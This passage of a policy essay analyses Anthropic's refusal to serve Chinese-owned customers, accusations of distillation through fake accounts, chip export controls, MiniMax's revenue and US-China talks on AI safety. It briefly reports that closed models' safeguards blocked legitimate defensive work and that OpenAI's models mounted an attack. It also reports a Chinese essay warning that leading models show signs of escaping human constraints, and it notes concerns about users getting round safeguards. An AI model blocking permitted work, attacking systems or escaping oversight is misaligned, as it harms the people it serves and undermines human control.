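But the lost revenue may have grown with Anthropic's business. If Chinese-owned customers had kept a 4.4% share of revenue, they would have brought in about $710 million in the first half of 2026. However, Anthropic was short of computing power and introduced weekly usage limits in August 2025 to ration heavy use of Claude, so it could sell other customers some of the capacity that Chinese-owned customers would have used.

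The ban may also have cost less because some Chinese customers evaded it. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report from July, says that the payments company Ant gained access through workarounds and that other companies used Microsoft's cloud through foreign subsidiaries. ByteDance employees said their company did not help them obtain Claude but had begun reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions, according to now Finance's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude* (2026).

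Anthropic cannot close these routes alone. About 47% of its 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Those partners therefore also have to find out who owns their customers. Anthropic began checking its own users' identity documents in April 2026.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that around 12 November, when an updated policy took effect, some users lost their accounts after showing Chinese passports, while others kept them. A passport is poor evidence of eligibility because it shows nationality but not where a person lives or who owns their employer. Anthropic had not said how many accounts it had closed.

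### China in Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic filed for a share listing on 26 October 2026. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), it told investors that future US rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China and that Beijing could restrict American models in return. It also warned that strict regulation in Western countries might let competitors elsewhere grow faster. That risk gives Anthropic a financial reason to want other limits on those competitors, such as chip controls.

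The filing also covers export controls on Anthropic's own products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company suspended access for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. Anthropic had earlier dismissed White House concerns that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*. Zhou notes that Anthropic also admitted its export compliance had not always been effective and said it had itself reported violations to the authorities.

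Chinese investors could not take part in Anthropic's IPO. Several banks refused orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing US rules on trade in defence products, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026). This probably did Anthropic little harm, since demand for the shares was about six times the supply.

### Disputes over training on model outputs

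Both American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training another model to produce similar answers. This can transfer skills in coding or reasoning at a fraction of the original cost. The dispute is over permission, since developers also distil their own large models into smaller ones.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek answered part of the charge that September, in material published with a paper in *Nature*, saying it had not deliberately trained on answers from OpenAI's models but that web pages in its training data contained many of them. This explanation is plausible, because such text was common online by then, but it does not settle whether people connected with DeepSeek also collected answers through OpenAI's API, as OpenAI suspected.

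In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting another 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts, according to The News International. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures because Anthropic holds the account records.

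| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Operators affiliated with Alibaba | 29 million |

DeepSeek's total of 150,000 exchanges would equal almost a fifth of the roughly 800,000 examples it used in one later stage of training its R1 model. Developers use far less data in these later stages, when they teach a model how to answer, than in earlier training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and the exchanges would make up about 0.002% of that, assuming 2,000 tokens each.

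Distillation also helps explain why Anthropic would turn away paying customers. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so 29 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost only $870,000. Long coding tasks could cost several times more, but the answers might still save a competitor far more than Anthropic earned from them. A company that cared only about profit could therefore ban such customers.

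Critics replied that American developers had also trained on other people's work without permission. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, made this point in February. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral position but does not refute the accusation that these companies used fake accounts and broke its terms of service.

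### Whether chip controls serve Anthropic's interests

Anthropic has supported chip controls more consistently than most large technology companies, and has increased its lobbying spending to promote them. In April 2025, it asked the US government to tighten the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule, and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales" and said American companies should focus on innovation, implying that Anthropic wanted protection from competition.

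Anthropic stands to gain from the controls. Chinese developers often charge much less than American ones. When MiniMax released its M2 model in October 2025, it advertised a price 8% that of Claude Sonnet. Having fewer good chips makes it harder for these competitors to train strong models and serve many customers.

The controls could also make computing power cheaper for Anthropic. According to Huxiu, it has committed more than $530 billion to computing services and leases over the next eight to ten years. If keeping Chinese buyers out lowered those costs by 1%, Anthropic would save $5.3 billion, many times what it says the ban on Chinese-owned customers cost it. The saving could be much smaller, since contracts may fix many of the prices and chipmakers may respond to lost Chinese sales by producing less.

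Amodei addressed the charge in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that the controls were "not a way to duck the competition" and that American companies would still need better models than Chinese ones. In his view, their purpose was to keep an authoritarian government from gaining a military advantage through AI. Anthropic has since cited the Chinese revenue it gave up as evidence that it acts against its short-term interests.

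The timing of Amodei's advocacy gives some support to both sides. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that he called for technological sanctions particularly after DeepSeek's success. That was when Chinese competition became a serious commercial threat. But he had already urged the Senate in July 2023 to secure the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic's revenue that year was only $41 million, and no Chinese developer was taking much business from it. He may have foreseen the competition, but the early date makes it less likely that he adopted the argument to protect sales.

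A comparison with OpenAI suggests that the ownership ban reflects something particular to Anthropic, whereas any American developer could gain from chip controls and other restrictions on its Chinese competitors. OpenAI faces the same competitors, and in March 2025 it proposed that the United States and its allies restrict some Chinese models and chips. But in July 2026 Anthropic still described itself as "the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to PRC-controlled companies". If the ban were plainly profitable, OpenAI would have had good reason to copy it. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI might have more Chinese-owned customers to lose through Microsoft.

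Anthropic's legal structure also gives its directors more freedom to act on their beliefs. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. These arrangements allow Anthropic to give up profitable business but do not require it to.

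### MiniMax's foreign revenue

MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, sells access to its models and runs consumer products such as the video generator Hailuo AI. More than 70% of its revenue came from outside mainland China in the nine months before it published its listing documents.

That share has since fallen. The table uses half-year figures from 卜 (2026), in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*, an article on the company's results.

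| Source of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside mainland China | $21.9m (71.8%) | $70.8m (60.8%) | 224% |
| Mainland China | $8.6m (28.2%) | $45.7m (39.2%) | 434% |
| Total | $30.4m | $116.6m | 283% |

MiniMax's foreign revenue more than tripled, but its domestic revenue grew faster. The foreign total covers more than 230 countries and regions, many of which are not China's rivals, so it is only an upper limit on the company's revenue from the United States and its allies.

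These sales earn little profit so far. At MiniMax's overall gross margin of 17.9%, $70.8 million of foreign revenue would yield about $12.7 million in gross profit, while the company spent $297 million on research and development in the same six months. Foreign customers matter mainly for future growth. *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (刘, 2026) reports founder Yan Junjie's statement that annual recurring revenue, a projection from current sales, had passed $800 million in August. If 60.8% of that also came from abroad, foreign sales would be about $486 million a year.

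In its listing documents, MiniMax warned investors about foreign rules on data, AI and investment, and about a lawsuit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed in California in September 2025, alleging that Hailuo AI copied their characters. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. At that rate, damages for 500 works would be $75 million, almost as much as MiniMax's 2025 revenue of $79 million.

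American chip controls are another risk, because MiniMax's headquarters in China would make it a Chinese customer under the November 2026 rule on remote access. Yan said in August that the company was adapting its newest models to Chinese chips and would soon start using a large cluster of them. Chinese chips reduce MiniMax's dependence on American suppliers, but it could still lose access to American customers.

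### Foreign sales and MiniMax's safety practices

Foreign revenue could make a developer more careful, since foreign courts can order it to pay damages and foreign governments can bar it from their markets. There is little public evidence that it has made MiniMax more careful. The company joined an international pledge to publish a framework for managing severe AI risks, but it was not among the twelve developers whose frameworks the evaluator METR listed in December 2025. It also did not sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models when the code opened for signature in 2025, though no other major Chinese developer did either.

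Anthropic's distillation accusation against MiniMax also fits poorly with the idea that foreign sales encourage caution. If the accusation is accurate, MiniMax broke an American company's rules on a large scale around the time it earned most of its revenue abroad.

Foreign pressure on MiniMax has been strongest over copyright, where the studios could sue. No customer or government can as easily penalise it for failing to publish tests of its models for dangerous abilities. Business customers may change this, because large companies often ask suppliers for evidence of security and legal compliance. Yan said business customers accounted for about 80% of recurring revenue in August 2026, up from about 30% a year earlier.

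### Low exposure and motive

Giving up existing sales in China is better evidence of a company's conviction than supporting restrictions when it has no Chinese revenue to lose. The more likely a purely commercial company would have been to do the same, the weaker this evidence is.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that security concerns or profit mainly drive a developer. A security-minded developer would support chip controls with a probability of 90%, and a profit-minded one with a probability of 70%, because the controls also hinder its competitors. For an ownership ban like Anthropic's, the corresponding figures are 80% and 30%. All four are assumptions. The chance that security is the main motive after each action is then:

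**After supporting chip controls: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%**

**After banning Chinese-owned customers: 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%**

The ban changes the observer's view considerably, while support for controls has little effect. But if distillation and scarce computing power also made the ban attractive to a profit-minded developer, the 30% should be higher. Raising it to 60% lowers the second result to about 57%, only slightly above the first.

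OpenAI's 2024 block is weaker evidence than Anthropic's ban, because it closed a market that was already largely out of reach and left sales through Microsoft in place. Conviction probably explains part of Anthropic's decision, since Amodei supported controls early and the company refused customers that OpenAI's models still reached. But the ban also mostly fits Anthropic's commercial interests. A better test of conviction would be a security rule that cost Anthropic a large share of its revenue and gave it no advantage over competitors. The June 2026 restrictions on its own models came close to meeting those conditions, but Anthropic had no choice about them.

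## Whether commercial ties help or hurt cooperation on AI safety

Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned customers, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States and China to work together on AI safety. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that "no nation can manage this alone" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to check each other's compliance, and later a global alert system. Companies that sell to both countries might make such agreements easier to reach, or might have reasons to oppose them.

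### What research on trade and war suggests

The traditional argument for trading with a rival is that both sides would lose the trade in a war. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997) that pairs of countries with more trade relative to the size of their economies had fewer military disputes between 1950 and 1985. Katherine Barbieri, however, found in *Economic Interdependence* (1996) that close economic ties made disputes more likely between 1870 and 1938.

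Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, offered a way to reconcile such findings in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996). He argued that current trade matters less than what leaders expect to happen to it. A state that depends on a partner gains from trade while it lasts but suffers if the partner cuts it off. In simplified form:

**Expected value of trade = p × B − (1 − p) × C**

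Here *B* is the benefit if trade continues, *C* is the cost of losing it, and *p* is the state's estimate of the chance that it will continue. Suppose *B* is 100 and *C* is 60. If *p* is 90%, trade is worth 84 and the state has good reason to keep the peace. If *p* is 30%, trade is worth −12, and leaders may prefer a confrontation now to a slow decline. Doubling the state's dependence doubles both values, so dependence can make either peace or conflict more likely. Copeland's examples of the low-expectations case include Germany before both world wars and, in his later work, Japan before its 1941 attack on the United States.

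By Copeland's reasoning, Nvidia's sales to China do little to prevent war unless Beijing expects them to continue. Washington has changed its rules on AI chips for China so often since 2022 that Beijing has little reason to expect this. The sales are also a small part of trade between the two countries. At the October 2026 quarter's rate, Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales would come to $9.6 billion a year, less than 2% of the roughly $580 billion of goods that the United States and China traded in 2024. If trade makes war between them less likely, other products account for most of the effect. Copeland was also explaining war, and states can avoid war without cooperating on anything as specific as AI testing.

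In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman examined how states use trade against each other. They pointed out that many global networks run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States did both with SWIFT, the Belgian company through which banks exchange payment messages. It used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing and pressed the company to disconnect Iranian banks.

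Nvidia's chips give Washington similar powers. Export licences are a chokepoint because Washington can refuse them to block sales, and tracking chips after export would be a form of surveillance. But blocking sales weakens the surveillance, because a country that fears losing access will look for other suppliers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described such a shift in November 2026, attributing a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

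### How sales could help verify an agreement

Supporters of trade can argue that it helps with verification. Washington can require location checks on American chips, which would help inspectors enforce a limit on computing power.

The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong show what this would cost. Together they have a total processing performance of about 9.5 billion, while Huawei's production target for 2026 comes to about 10 billion. If Beijing admitted all of them and Huawei met its target, the share of this new computing power on American chips would be:

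**9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 10) ≈ 49%**

If the chips were sold, inspectors could in principle track almost half of the new supply, instead of none. But the sale would also nearly double that supply, from 10 billion to 19.5 billion. Selling the chips before an agreement exists would also be a poor bargain for Washington, which could instead offer them in return for tracking and access to Huawei's production records. The verification argument is therefore much stronger for selling chips as part of an agreement than for selling them now.

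### Whether companies carry standards and contacts

Companies that operate in both countries could also spread safety practices and introduce people to each other. Business leaders have access to the two countries' summits. The White House said in a statement quoted by Fox News (2026) that heads of large American companies joined part of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. In September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk attended the state dinner for Xi in Washington, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

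Attending a dinner is weak evidence of influence on safety policy. The executives who argued most publicly for international safety measures that month had little direct business in China. Altman joined Amodei at the Security Council and called for countries to report AI incidents quickly. Executives can evidently see a reason to cooperate without having Chinese customers. MiniMax's record is also weak evidence that foreign sales spread safety standards.

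### How revenue could turn companies against an agreement

An agreement to limit computing power would need export rules, chip tracking and reports on large users. Nvidia opposed several such measures while it hoped to sell more to China. Its lobbying made these verification tools harder to adopt, even though nobody had proposed them as part of a treaty.

Chinese revenue may not be the main obstacle, however, because a limit that applied to both countries would also reduce Nvidia's sales at home. If it cut worldwide purchases of the company's data-centre products by 5% from the October 2026 quarter's level of $107.6 billion, Nvidia would lose about $5.4 billion a quarter, more than twice what it earned from licensed Hopper sales to China. A chip company with no Chinese customers would still have a strong reason to oppose such an agreement.

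### How sales could use up a lead

Critics of chip sales also worry about time. A developer that is well ahead can pause to study a dangerous model without losing its position, and faster rivals shorten the pause it can afford. Let *L* be the current lead in months, *M* the smallest lead the developer is willing to keep, and *r* the rival's speed, where 1 means one month of progress per month:

**Longest affordable pause = (L − M) ÷ r**

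If a developer has an eight-month lead, must keep at least two months of it, and faces a rival moving at speed 1, it can pause for up to six months. If chip sales cut the lead to seven months and raise the rival's speed to 1.25, the longest possible pause falls to four months.

When Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk", ABC News reported. OpenAI also slowed its work that month, and Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

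But a lead over China gives the leader time to pause only if nobody else is close behind. If another American company is one month behind, the formula gives the leader almost no time to pause, however few chips China has. The leader must also choose to use that time for safety. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", and Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Neither proposed using the lead to pause. The argument against chip sales is therefore much stronger if American developers also agree to slow down together, or if their government makes them.

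Export controls also make diplomacy harder. A country that is behind may see safety rules as a way to keep it behind. Pakistan, a founding member of a new Chinese-led AI organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests for the September summit. The United States and China each see the other as "the problem", according to the full title of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

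### Whether scandal spoils other contact

The Megaspeed affair gave officials one reason to distrust commercial contact with China, and alleged theft of AI technology gave them another. Before the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

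These suspicions have not stopped government talks. Bessent said the spying allegations against Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, did not come up when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The scandal may do more damage to cooperation between engineers than at higher levels. In his Senate statement on 3 December, Huang said he had not clearly seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics until recently, and promised stronger security policies and training. Other companies may respond by telling their engineers to avoid Chinese counterparts. That would protect trade secrets but also end useful conversations about how to test a model. There is no public evidence yet that this has happened, and it would be hard to observe from outside.

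### Government talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials represented the United States, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the Chinese delegation used the meeting to complain about American technology restrictions. That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

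Trump and Xi met three times in the first eleven months of 2026. After the Beijing summit in May, Fudan University (2026) credited the leaders with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of responses to the visit, specialists discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels.

At the September summit, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical, except that the American one called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one called it AI. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was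 unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

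According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, which would allow an officer to launch an operation and leave AI to choose every target. The Chinese state media account *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement. By late November neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

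Trump told NBC that he and China's leader favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he opposed global AI regulation in a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders.

The table compares these results with US policy on chip sales at the time.

| Meeting | Result on AI | US chip policy and sales |
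|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | H20 sold without a licence; stronger chips restricted |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | H20 sold without a licence; stronger chips restricted |
| Beijing, May 2026 | AI included in a wider dialogue | H200 licensed, but no sales by late April |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | H200 shipments under way |
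| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions, by the US account | Remote access restricted three days earlier; H200 shipments stopped |

Cooperation has not depended on looser chip controls. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips on 16 November, and Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump on 19 November. But five meetings is a small number, and the agreements required little of either government. China might demand more in return for a binding limit. It has also broken off other security talks over unrelated disputes. In July 2024, for example, it suspended nuclear arms control consultations because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

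The 2026 AI talks took place at economic and trade negotiations in New York on 20 September, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting Geneva. Officials who already met regularly over tariffs could add AI to their agenda without setting up a new forum.

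A drawback of this arrangement is that if safety measures become something to trade for chips, each government may withhold measures it would otherwise have adopted for its own protection. Trade officials are used to exchanging concessions, and China wants fewer export controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded in May that Beijing was trying to forestall new ones. Bessent's account suggests that no such trade had happened by November, since he said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

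Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes strong joint action very difficult. The results so far fit her assessment.

### Scientists' dialogues and companies' promises

Scientists have gone further than governments in saying what should be forbidden, though only in non-binding statements. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings, began in Britain in October 2023 and had also been held in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai by July 2025. Participants included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval,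 or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice they called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

Some of the relationships behind the dialogues came from earlier commercial research, though the dialogues themselves were not a product of current sales. Zhang Yaqin once ran Microsoft's Beijing research lab, which Zhang Hongjiang, another participant, helped to found. Their time at an American company probably made contact with foreign scientists easier. But universities can create such relationships too. Yao spent decades at American universities before returning to China in 2004.

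Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Beijing developer Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to promise to publish plans for managing severe AI risks. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. None of the three appeared on METR's December 2025 list of developers with published frameworks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, made separate promises on matters such as safety teams and testing through a Chinese industry alliance.

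Foreign revenue explains little of this pattern. Zhipu earned most of its money in China, yet it signed in Seoul before MiniMax did, which earned most of its money abroad. Huawei signed the domestic promises although it had almost no business left in the United States. Signing also did not protect a company's access to American technology. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, eight months after it signed in Seoul.

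Leading AI developers share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the six members, none of them Chinese, agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. Their ties to China varied widely. Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers that September, while Meta had earned about 11% of its 2024 revenue from advertisers based in China.

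Meta's large Chinese revenue did not bring a Chinese developer into the Forum. Trust and law probably matter more than commercial ties. American companies are unlikely to discuss weaknesses in their models with companies they accuse of copying those models, and sharing some technical details with foreigners could require an export licence.

### What China says about the risks

Chinese leaders increasingly describe advanced AI as dangerous. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed before the September summit's results came out that the two countries continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. In Shenzhen he again called for AI to remain under human control.

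In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and raised the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

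China's statements about responsible AI could partly serve its diplomacy. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Such statements help it recruit members, especially while Trump rejects global rules. But party officials are an important audience for *Qiushi*, so the essay is better evidence of real concern than a speech at a summit. A rule that made Chinese developers delay a dangerous model would be much stronger evidence than any of these statements that Beijing takes the risk seriously.

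### Chemical companies and the ozone layer

Companies once dropped their opposition to an international agreement restricting their own products. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted broad restrictions for years, although CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. In 1986 DuPont came to support international limits. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year, agreeing to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

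Export revenue seems to have made European producers more resistant to cuts in CFCs. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that European companies exported about a third of their CFCs, while the United States used nearly everything it made. European governments held out longer against deep cuts. This fits the idea that companies oppose agreements that would reduce their foreign sales, though European producers also faced less pressure at home.

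DuPont changed its position partly for commercial reasons. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company expected to profit from substitutes, which it could sell at higher prices once governments restricted CFCs. It also expected American regulation and wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely, and expanded it again in 1986. The threat of regulation therefore helped to produce the substitutes that made DuPont willing to accept limits on CFCs.

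Trade also gave the protocol some force, because members were barred from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside. In 1990 members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and China joined the protocol the following year. Market access can thus help an agreement if governments make it conditional on membership. Sales without that condition would not have had this effect.

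The comparison with AI has limits. Nobody gained a military advantage from CFCs, and relatively few factories made them. Powerful AI chips also have no obvious substitute. The closest equivalent might be a chip with reliable built-in verification. If governments required such chips and Nvidia could supply them before its competitors, the company might come to support the rule, as DuPont did.

AI developers may already have an interest similar to DuPont's. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily satisfy the safety system OpenAI and Anthropic propose, which involves extensive testing and verification. That makes their support less idealistic, but DuPont's was useful even though it was partly selfish.

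### Hardware, research and access to models

Selling hardware has the largest effects on cooperation, both good and bad. Chips could help verify an agreement on computing power, but they also add to a rival's computing power for years, and selling them requires little personal contact. The drawbacks are immediate, while the main benefit is hypothetical because no such agreement exists. An offer to sell chips as part of an agreement would be much easier to defend.

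Joint research creates more contact for less money. A small lab gives a company little revenue to protect, but its staff may know each other for decades. The danger of sharing research depends on the subject. Researchers can explain how they test whether a model deceives users without handing over the model, but a better training method would directly help a competitor. Techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably fall in between, because they also make it more useful. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods is therefore a sensible place to begin, particularly if both sides withhold test questions that would reveal how to make a weapon.

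A company that sells access to its models keeps more control than one that sells chips, because it can close a customer's account at once. But customers can still use the models' outputs to train their own, and bans lead some of them to open fake accounts, which leaves the seller knowing less about who they are.

Chinese developers often avoid this trade-off by releasing open models that anyone can download. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that in the summer of 2026 his team had used a Chinese open model to fight off an attack by OpenAI's models, because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its defensive work. The team could use the model without becoming the developer's customer. Because people can use open models this way, their developers usually cannot cut off a dangerous user, and neither government can rely on sales contracts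 to control how the models are used.
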